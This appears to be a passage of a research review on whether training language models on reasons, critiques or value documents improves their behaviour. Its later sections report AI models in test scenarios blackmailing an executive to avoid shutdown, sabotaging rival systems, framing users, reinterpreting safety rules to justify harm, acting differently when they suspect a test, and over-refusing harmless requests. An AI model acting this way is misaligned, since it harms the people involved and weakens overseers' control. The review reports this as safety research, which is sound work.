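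Augmentation adds conclusions to the training data without the reasons for them, so its failure doesn't show that training on explanations would fail. It does show that a model can learn many conclusions without learning to draw similar ones from other facts. Stepwise internalization trains on the steps that lead to each conclusion, which might carry over better to other facts. But its successes in arithmetic came on new problems of a kind the model had practiced hundreds of thousands of times, and a model reasoning about newly learned facts has had no such practice with them.

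## Do explanations of why an answer is wrong or worse help?

Besides written steps for reaching an answer, developers can train a model on text that judges an existing answer, such as a reason for preferring one reply to another or an account of where a solution goes wrong. A model doesn't need to write such text to answer a new question, so it is easy to leave out in use. In most of these studies, though, the model still writes out its reasoning.

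### A reason for each preference

Chat models often train on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, introduced a way to learn from such pairs without reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred reply y₁ relative to the rejected reply y₂, and measures both against a frozen copy of the model. If π is the trained model's probability and π₀ the frozen copy's, the loss for prompt x is

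L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the preferred reply's probability and halved the other's, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

The pair shows which reply won but not why. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had a language model write a reason r for each preference, and added a term for predicting it:

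L = L_DPO − γ log π(r | x, y₁ preferred to y₂)

γ sets the weight of the reason. When the model predicts the reason, it has the prompt, both replies and the outcome in its context. When it answers a user, it has only the prompt and doesn't write a reason, as in separate-target training.

The training data were 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the reasons it was trained on, and GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies to 512 test prompts. On Orca, the model trained with ordinary DPO levelled off at about 9,000 pairs, where it won roughly 60% of comparisons with the model it started from. Training with reasons reached that win rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%.

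On this measure, adding 3,000 reasons helped about as much as adding 6,000 preference pairs. The comparison didn't control for the amount of text, but extra text probably doesn't explain the result. The two replies in an Orca pair average about 1,760 characters together, while the reasons printed as examples are a few hundred characters each, so 6,000 more pairs would have added much more text than the reasons did.

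A bigger problem is that the judge, GPT-4o, was asked which reply was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", and many of the reasons used in training praised conciseness. On Orca, ordinary DPO produced replies 5.6 times as long as training with reasons did, so the win rates partly measure brevity. Training with reasons also helped on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that can correct for length, but on a trivia test it added only 0.8 points with Orca and 1.6 with UltraFeedback.

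The benefit also depended on the model and the reasons. Zephyr-7B-Beta only tied with its DPO version when trained on detailed reasons, but won 55% to 58% of comparisons when trained on more general ones. When Just and colleagues attached reasons to the wrong pairs, the resulting model lost 99% of comparisons with one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed lost 87%. Neither test included ordinary DPO, but a win rate below 1% suggests that mismatched reasons harmed training.

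Their theoretical argument doesn't explain these gains. It compares error bounds for predicting preferences with and without a reason as input, but the trained chat model has no reason in its input when it replies.

### Critiques in place of solutions

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to judge solutions instead of imitating them. They took a question x and a solution y that might be wrong, and had GPT-4o write a critique c ending in a verdict. The loss covers only the critique:

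L = −log P(c | x, y)

In one example, a student writes that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. The critique corrects this to meiosis and accepts the rest of the answer, but marks the whole answer wrong. A critique can therefore provide a missing fact or part of a correct solution as well as a judgement.

They trained three 7-billion-parameter base models on 50,000 examples each, mostly mathematics questions from the WebInstruct collection. More than half of the original solutions were wrong, so they also trained on solutions that GPT-4o had checked and on solutions it had written. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics tests.

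| Training | DeepSeek-Math | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original solutions | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Solutions GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Solutions GPT-4o wrote | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques GPT-4o wrote | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat training on the best set of solutions by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. But the test prompt called for step-by-step reasoning, so a model trained on critiques still wrote out a solution, though not a critique. The gains show that training on critiques improved the written solutions, but not how it affects a model that answers directly.

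The length of the critiques accounts for little of their advantage. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on critiques about as long as ordinary solutions, it scored 55.2, still 4.8 points higher than when it was trained on GPT-4o's solutions. Mixing 50,000 solutions from another dataset into the critiques lowered the score from 57.1 to 54.8, and training on those solutions after the critiques lowered it to 51.6.

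Some of the gap may exist because imitation harmed the model. Qwen2.5 scored slightly lower after training on GPT-4o's solutions than before. Training on critiques may have disrupted the model's own way of solving problems less, but it also raised the score by 11.2 points over the untrained model.

The critiques didn't have to be perfect. In a sample of 50, about 20% contained mistakes, such as rejecting a sound step or missing an error. Qwen2.5-Math scored 52.0 when trained on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, though this was only 1.6 points higher than when it was trained on GPT-4o's solutions. Critiquing at test time didn't help. On the MATH test, at the same low sampling temperature, the trained model scored 78.8 when it only solved the problem and 77.2 or 77.9 when it also critiqued and revised its work.

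*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same objective to train models on critiques of different solutions to a single problem. One problem can teach a model little new mathematics, so gains from this training would suggest critiques mostly bring out abilities the model already has.

The method can also fail on models that already reason at length. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) found that training such a model on the short WebInstruct critiques made it worse. Critiques from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, worked better than critiques the model wrote itself. The original gains came from base models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so they may not carry over to current reasoning models.

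### A self-assessment after the answer

In *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to assess their own answers. Each full training sequence contains reasoning, an answer, a marker, a written evaluation and a predicted score. At inference, the model still generates the reasoning and answer but stops at the marker, so the evaluation adds no computation.

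The training loss has three parts:

L = L_solve + L_judge + L_RL

L_solve is the loss on the reasoning and answer in the original dataset. L_judge is the loss on an evaluation and score written by GPT-4.1, with the reasoning and answer given as context. The researchers kept a judging example only if GPT-4.1 had judged its own answer accurately, whether or not the answer was correct.

For L_RL, the model writes eight full sequences per question. A reinforcement-learning method called GRPO then favors the sequences that earn more reward than the others in the group. The rewards are for a correct answer, a complete format and an accurate self-assessment. The last of these is

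R = 1 − |predicted score − true score|

If the model gives a wrong answer a score of 1 for correctness, for example, it earns nothing for that judgement.

The table gives average accuracy on the GSM8K word problems for two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.2 model, which range from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Solutions only | 60.12 |
| Solutions and evaluations | 63.37 |
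| Solutions and reinforcement learning together | 64.87 |
| The same, with an evaluation after the answer | 65.93 |
| Full method without L_judge | 67.02 |
| Full method | 67.93 |

The full method scores 7.8 points higher than training on solutions alone, but reinforcement learning without any self-assessment gives 4.8 of those points. Training on GPT-4.1's evaluations added 3.3 points without reinforcement learning and 0.9 points, or about 12 answers on a test of about 1,300 questions, with the rest of the method in place.

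Results on other datasets were uneven. On StrategyQA, the full method beat solution training followed by reinforcement learning by 4.6 points, or about ten of roughly 230 questions. On MathQA, one model gained 3.2 points over the same baseline and the other two hardly changed. Fei and colleagues didn't match the amount of training text or test an equal number of extra solutions. Answers also had to appear in an exact format to count as correct, so some of the gains may come from better formatting.

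*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which the model gets a separate reward for correctly judging its own answer and an adjustable weight sets how much that judgement counts.

### Critiques of an agent's mistakes

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison by holding the mistakes fixed and varying only what the model learns to write about them. It tested four models from the Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 families as agents on two benchmarks. The agents handled airline and retail customer service in τ²-Bench and shopped in a simulated online store in WebShop.

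Each student first attempted the training tasks. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every turn with access to information the student lacked, such as the correct actions. For each mistake, it wrote a critique and a corrected action. The training examples kept the mistake in context, followed by a message marking it as wrong. The student learned to write the critique, the correction or both. The baseline, action distillation, removed the mistake and trained on the correction alone.

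The table gives success rates on new tasks in percent, averaged over the four students.

| Training | Customer service | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| Action distillation | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Correction, with the mistake in context | 52.7 | 52.2 |
| Critique only | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Critique and correction | 57.1 | 62.0 |

Critiques alone beat corrections alone for all four students on both benchmarks, by 5.0 points on average. One student's gain of 17.7 points on the shopping tasks raises that average considerably, and the other seven results average 3.1 points. The comparison matches the number of examples but not the number of tokens. A critique is probably longer than a corrected click on a web page, so the extra text could have contributed to the gains.

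During tests, nobody criticized the agents or asked them to criticize themselves. They could still write private reasoning before acting, so again only the critique was absent.

The critiques helped less when the expert lacked the privileged information. Average success in customer service fell by 7.5 points across the three smaller students, and two of them did worse than they did with action distillation using an informed expert's corrections.

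Training on the expert's complete solutions sometimes worked better than training on critiques with corrections. In customer service, two of the three smaller students scored higher with complete solutions, by 3.8 and 1.7 points, but the third scored 7.0 points lower. In the online store, students trained on complete solutions learned to keep searching but not when to buy, and they succeeded only 15% to 19% of the time, less often than before training.

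*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a teacher nor corrected actions. Qwen3.5-4B tried to fix software problems, wrote an account of each attempt, and was then trained only on the account's tokens. The attempt's actions stayed in the context, so the gradient could still change how the model represented them.

On 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. GRPO reached 48.0% after twice as many updates, solving six fewer problems. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the paper reports 26.8% in the abstract and 29.0% in the main text, compared with 23.9% before training and 25.3% for GRPO.

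The explanations the model learned to write also affected how it worked. Light and colleagues trained one version to explain how it could have solved each completed task more directly. In later attempts, this version wrote 11.7% fewer tokens and took 13.1% fewer turns than the version trained on ordinary accounts, although the training did not explicitly penalize length.

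## Do models trained on reasons for good conduct behave better?

An agent can learn from a critique why an action failed, but some harmful actions would succeed. To help a model avoid those, a developer can try to teach it why they are wrong. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did this to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes a harmful action to protect itself or its goal.

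### Three chances to misbehave

Their tests are honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to do harm. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on that model's safety tests, describes them. In the blackmail scenario, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns that it can blackmail the chief technology officer to avoid a shutdown. In the research scenario, it can sabotage a competing AI's work, and in the crime scenario it can frame a user for serious crimes. The last two test whether the model will do harm for goals such as wealth or power.

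The main chat-data experiments used Claude Sonnet 4. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published its first study of such scenarios, so the pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of them. The model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. They think that, outside such chats, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In the sabotage scenario, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

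### Correct behavior with more or less deliberation

The researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. They used about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, and had a language model filter out any in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on the remaining transcripts reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

They then tried responses written under instructions that they deleted before training. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within society's rules. The model was to argue for changing any rule it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

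Two of the training transcripts show what the instruction changed. In the one written with the instruction, the model has a chance to falsify performance data. It lists its obligations, says the change would falsify records, and decides to object through proper channels. In the one written without it, the model has a chance to sabotage a rival system that assesses damaged ships. It spends most of its analysis on the situation and its goals, then rejects sabotage in one sentence.

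But that sentence also gives a reason, which is that sabotage would compromise the model's integrity. The 15% result therefore came from training on examples with less ethical deliberation, and because some of them still contained reasons, this isn't equivalent to label-only training.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Training on near copies of a test can improve the score without changing how a model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore created the "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice. In each dilemma, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

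In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks about a rule requiring human approval for automated defenses that might affect more than 10% of the network. The rule was introduced after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, but attacks now move faster than the analysts can approve a response. Claude declines to recommend a new threshold, explaining that people who know the grid should make such a consequential decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval under the existing rule.

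The pipeline for producing these conversations has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts can cover.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it.
5. Sample a response under an added instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
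6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate this data because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, filtered for correct behavior | 30 million | 15% |
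| Near-test scenarios, best added instruction | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | not given | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | not given | 19% |

(The 1% for the full difficult advice dataset follows from the 19-fold reduction that Kutasov and colleagues credit to step 6. Their introduction gives the result as zero.)

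Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Skipping the revision of the prompts made no clear difference, but skipping Claude's revision of the responses removed almost all of the benefit, even though the unrevised responses came from a model with an added instruction. An instruction alone had been enough when the training scenarios resembled the tests.

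Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on difficult advice scored best overall on misaligned behavior, ahead of models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of near-test scenarios. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included near-test scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

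These results would make sense if reasons help determine which rule a model learns. Ten thousand correct refusals fit a narrow rule about avoiding one kind of trap as well as they fit a broad rule about honesty or human oversight. An explanation that cites oversight favors the broad rule, which also applies when the model itself has something to lose.

### What else changed with the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions", but their experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons. When Claude rewrites a response to fit the constitution, it may change the advice, tone and amount of detail as well as the justification. The advice and near-test scenarios differ even more, including in who faces the dilemma and whether the model has to act. A cleaner experiment, which none of the datasets in the table provides, would keep every recommended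 action and either remove only its justification or replace the justification with irrelevant text of the same length.

The advice data also resembled the tests more in subject than in format. To generate the dilemmas, the researchers described the behavior that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The power-grid conversation, for example, is about human control over an automated system, which is also at stake when a company decides to shut an AI down.

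Some training changes that added no reasons also helped. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues left users' harmful requests unchanged but added more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that the model never needed. Scores on the honeypots then improved somewhat faster. They also found that placing an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training lowered the misalignment rate further. Part of the benefit in other datasets may therefore come from varied training situations and from the contrast between prompt and response.

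*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) gives some evidence that the content of a constitution matters. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and trained versions of it on responses revised under different constitutions. Versions trained under consequentialist, deontological and virtue-based constitutions each shifted towards the matching outlook on a separate test, while a "subordinate" constitution had a weaker effect. If revision had taught only a general tendency to be good, the versions shouldn't have differed in this way. But the constitutions could change what a response recommended as well as the reasons it gave, so this study doesn't separate the effects of the two either.

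Anthropic was studying its own models with its own tests, and Claude wrote much of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other laboratories may get different results, and say they cannot fully explain why the methods work. The difference between 19% and 1% is still large enough to be good evidence that revising the responses helped these models, but it is weaker evidence that the reasons in those responses caused the improvement.

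### Did the model reason before it acted?

The training data contained no extended thinking, but the printed test transcripts show models deliberating before they act.

In one of these tests, the model learns of an affair involving Kyle, who could cancel its shutdown. A typical model that chooses blackmail calls it an ethical gray area but proceeds because its goal is important and the stakes are high. After training on difficult advice, the model considers five options. It rejects blackmail as manipulative and unethical, notes that the company's leaders approved the shutdown through a legitimate process, and decides to comply.

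The prompt contains no explanation, but the model writes one before it acts. Training seems to have changed what the model writes, and its action may depend on that text. The experiment shows that reasons learned while advising other people can carry over to a model's own decisions as an agent. It doesn't measure the effect of training without written reasoning, because the models could reason in writing before acting.

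Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from the agentic misalignment suite on Claude Sonnet 4.5, half with extended thinking and half without. The model took deceptive actions twice without extended thinking and never with it, so it didn't need extended thinking to behave well. However, it could still reason in its visible reply, and Anthropic didn't compare it with a matching model trained without reasons.

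Sonnet 4.5 was also more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations linked to this suspicion, misbehavior increased in some cases. Even then, the model showed no more misalignment than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. The researchers concluded that awareness of being tested explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on some evaluations, but not all of it.

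This makes later scores hard to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude models have scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation since Haiku 4.5. But according to a passage of the Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld full results for a related suite because the model often said it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would act in a real situation. A perfect score on these scenarios also doesn't rule out other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that several later Claude models still took unauthorized actions in new simulations.

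### Refusals with the reason added or removed

An experiment outside Anthropic comes closer to varying only the reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safety-training responses into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains it. They kept the requests the same and changed which parts of the response the model learned to write.

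They trained four base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. A larger language model then judged whether the trained models complied with new requests. The table gives the compliance rates of two of these models, in percent. The jailbreak column is an average over four collections of attempts to get around a model's safety training. The other columns cover harmless requests that only sound dangerous, from two collections, XSTest and OKTest.

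| Model | Response in training | Jailbreaks (lower is better) | XSTest (higher is better) | OKTest (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal only | 25 | 48 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal, then rationale | 21 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale only | 20 | 71 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal only | 27 | 56 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal, then rationale | 16 | 49 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | Rationale only | 15 | 75 | 77 |

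Adding a rationale after the refusal is a form of answer-first training. It reduced the two models' compliance with jailbreaks by 4 and 11 points, and compliance fell on all four collections for both. Because the refusal comes first, the comparison comes close to measuring the training-only effect on conduct. The result favors giving reasons, but the rationales also made the training responses longer, and the comparison has no control with irrelevant text.

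The added rationale didn't make the models better at recognizing harmless requests. Compliance with these requests fell in three of the four comparisons and rose by two points in the fourth. Kim and Kim blame the stock refusal, which they think teaches models to react to superficial features such as a dangerous-sounding phrase. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on refusals and rationales apologized and refused, while the one trained only on rationales gave instructions.

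Training on the rationale without the refusal raised compliance with harmless requests by 19 to 32 points compared with training on both. All the versions in the table complied with straightforward harmful requests at most 6% of the time. But a rationale-only model opens a refusal with its reason, so the models also differ in what they write as they decide whether to comply. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to training alone.

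The wording of the rationale also mattered. Specific rationales named the act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", while generic ones referred only to "this kind of behavior". With specific rationales, the Llama model complied with 80% and 72% of the harmless requests in the two collections, compared with 66% and 60% with generic ones. Compliance with harmful requests also rose slightly. Naming the harmful act may help the model connect its refusal to that act rather than to phrases that also appear in harmless requests.

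*Think Before Refusal* (2025) addresses the same problem by putting the rationale first in training, so the model learns to reflect before it refuses. Deliberative alignment similarly trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In both cases, the benefit may come from the reasoning at test time.

### Beliefs that the training text almost never states

If a model could infer the reasons behind good conduct from examples alone, developers might not need to state those reasons. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related possibility for beliefs about the self in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They drew on the theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy, in which a single belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts to events, what they notice and how they explain what happened.

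For each of six beliefs, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Three of the beliefs were negative (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and three were their opposites. Automated screening rejected reactions that named a belief or explained the speaker's thinking, and words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of those that remained. The training text therefore showed how someone with the belief would react, but almost never stated the belief or gave reasons.

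The researchers then tested ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. The models generated no text, so written reasoning could not have affected their choices.

The analysis covered five kinds of question that the training had left out, including what a person notices and why an event happened. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training on that belief, they chose it 31% to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this shift. The models also did more than become generally more negative or positive. Among replies with the same tone as the trained belief, they chose the one for that belief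 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% for an even split.

The training affected other tasks too. Models trained on reactions written from a belief of being incapable were more likely to choose "I don't know" on factual questions than models trained on the opposite belief. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. When that option wasn't available, the two versions got about equally many questions right, so the difference didn't come from what they knew. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in only four of the 343 training replies.

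This generalization doesn't seem to come from clear hints about the belief. Wu and colleagues trained one model only on the half of the sentences from which the belief was harder to infer, though these still contained some information about it. The overall shift was 4.3 points smaller, but the effect spread to other kinds of question in about the same proportion. Models trained on their own reactions also changed their judgements about other people. This transfer ran in the opposite direction to the one in the difficult advice experiment, where advice to other people changed the model's own behaviour.

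Explicit reasons are therefore not always necessary for training to have broad effects, even when a model writes nothing before it chooses. The experiment didn't test whether reasons add anything, because no model was trained on the same reactions with the belief explained. Consistency also mattered. Replacing some replies with reactions from a different belief made the effect less specific to the intended belief than replacing them with neutral reactions did. Correct refusals may come from many motives, which could be one reason 10,000 of them had so little effect on Claude.

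The belief these models acquired also depended little on the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift in one Llama model fell from about 22 points to 6 and was no longer specific to the trained belief, so much of the change was a general preference for certain kinds of reply. An agent that could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown has to work out how a principle applies to its situation, and these results don't show that training on reactions without stated reasons can teach a model to do that.

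## Do documents explaining a model's values change what it learns from later examples?

Wu and colleagues' models picked up a belief from reactions that almost never stated it. A developer can also do the opposite and explicitly teach a model which values it should have, and why, before showing it examples of how to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes what the model learns from the examples.

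A model spec is a developer's written description of how a model should behave. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and the training that produces a chat assistant. In model spec midtraining, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. Alignment fine-tuning then trains the model on conversations that demonstrate the intended behavior. At test time, the prompt contains neither the spec nor the documents.

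The documents are mainly meant to influence how the model generalizes from the conversations. If they work as intended, two models trained on different documents should learn different things from the same conversations.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li and colleagues started with chat transcripts in which the assistant says it prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from liking things that are cheap and easy to get, from liking things associated with America, or just from a taste in cheese. As with the questions about the baseball pitcher, the transcripts don't show which rule is intended.

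The researchers wrote two specs that listed the same cheese preferences. One explained them by affordability, and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on identical cheese transcripts.

In tests on subjects other than cheese, the model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The model trained on the pro-American documents expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds.

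The result resembles the one for reinforcement-learning agents, which followed whichever feature their explanations had mentioned. But documents in favor of America might make a model more pro-American even without the cheese transcripts. To check this, Li and colleagues trained models on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the transcripts. These models generalized less well than those trained on both the documents and the transcripts.

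*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* measured this more directly by repeating the experiment on six models. If T is how often a model expresses the value, the combined effect of the documents and the cheese transcripts is

T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model expresses the value 50% of the time without either kind of training, 55% after training on only the cheese transcripts, 60% after training on only the documents, and 80% after training on both. If the two effects added up, the model would express the value 65% of the time, so the other 15 points come from combining them. The table gives these extra points as a fraction (0.15 for 15 points), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

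| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 (−0.08 to 0.00) | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) |
| Gemma | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08) |
| OLMo | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Qwen | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.02) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.20 (0.14 to 0.26) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Granite | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |

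Six of the twelve effects are clearly positive and a seventh is just above zero. Only Granite shows a clear effect for both values. On Llama, the affordability documents added nothing to the cheese transcripts. On OLMo, Qwen and Mistral-Nemo, models with the pro-American documents expressed stronger pro-American views when they skipped the cheese transcripts than when they trained on them. (OLMo's combined effect is still positive because the cheese transcripts lowered its score even more without the documents.)

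The reproduction was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and it used one training seed per condition. It still suggests that the effect in the cheese experiment can occur, but that whether it does depends on the model and the value.

### Agents that might be replaced

Li and colleagues then tested the method on agentic misalignment. The model manages a company's email, finds out from the messages that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking company information or endangering an employee.

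The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgment. It argues that a model knows too little to justify harmful means by their ends, and it uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Each fine-tuning conversation had one user message and one model reply, with no tools. The tests therefore differ from the training in both format and stakes.

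As a baseline, the researchers used only the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024. In this stage, a model with safety rules in its prompt writes reasoning and answers. Developers then delete the rules and train a model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them by itself. The baseline omitted the reinforcement learning that Guan and colleagues used next.

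*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reran the same tests on the models Li and colleagues released. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added alignment training | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
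| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The main results, a fall from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%, combine the effects of the documents and the conversations. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the documents, which is 43 percentage points on Qwen2.5 but only 7 on Qwen3, or about 3 in the repeated tests. The original figures are averages over four seeds. The stress test also repeated the fine-tuning stage on Qwen2.5, reusing the weights Li and colleagues released after training on the documents. Misalignment was 6% with the documents and 44% without them, so the larger effect doesn't seem to depend on one particular fine-tuning run.

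The documents also helped when the fine-tuning conversations contained no reasoning. On both Qwen models, training on the documents and these conversations worked better than training on conversations with reasoning but no documents. A developer might therefore be able to teach a model to reason well about its values without training it on written reasoning. Li and colleagues think this could be useful because training directly on a model's reasoning could make that reasoning less reliable for monitoring the model.

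The models could reason in writing when tested, and Li and colleagues analyzed this reasoning. As with the difficult advice data, the documents were absent from the prompt, but the model could restate the documents' arguments before it acted. The results therefore show that training on the documents had an effect, but they don't measure that effect when the model answers without reasoning first. The cheese tests may depend less on written reasoning, since stating a preference between two items takes only a few words.

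### How many conversations can documents replace?

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents misbehaved less at every number of conversations. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many conversations to do as well. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many if the conversations contained no reasoning and about 10 times as many if they did.

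With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions came close to zero misalignment, so the test could no longer show a difference between them. The model may be able to learn everything the documents taught it from many good examples instead, or a harder test might still have revealed a difference. These comparisons used a single seed.

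### Rules with reasons or more rules

The documents in these experiments taught values along with the reasons for them, so the gains could have come from either. Li and colleagues separated the two by writing three versions of a spec around the same five rules. One version gave only the rules. Another explained the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many narrower rules and was as long as the version with reasons. All three used the same amount of training data.

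Both the reasons and the extra rules reduced agentic misalignment. A model can therefore generalize better from a more detailed spec even if the added detail isn't an explanation. A comparison with only the short spec would have overstated the effect of the reasons.

The reasons had a clearer advantage on policy misuse, Li and colleagues' term for a model reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this happened, in percent.

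| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with more specific rules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

A hypothetical rule requiring a model to protect its work from interference could, if taken literally, seem to justify resisting a shutdown. A model that has learned the rule's purpose has less reason to read it that way.

This is one of the few comparisons in research on model behavior that varies the reasons while keeping the rules and the amount of text the same. But each spec also had its own fine-tuning conversations, which included written reasoning. The reasons may have worked partly by changing the reasoning the model learned to write, so the documents alone might have had a smaller effect.

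### Examples that contradict the documents

Some of the examples a model sees after midtraining may reward the wrong behavior. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* replaced some of the good conversations used to train Qwen2.5 with ones that violated the spec. The documents gave some protection, but it didn't last as the bad conversations accumulated. When 2% of the conversations were bad, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and was 65% without them. When 20% were bad, misalignment with the documents reached 67%, as high as before any alignment training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its starting level only when 80% of the conversations were bad.

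The original study concluded that midtraining was robust to such examples. According to the stress test, the chart behind that conclusion starts at about 50% misalignment even with no bad conversations, while another chart in the same paper shows 5% for the same condition. If the higher starting point is a mistake, it would have hidden most of the increase in misalignment.

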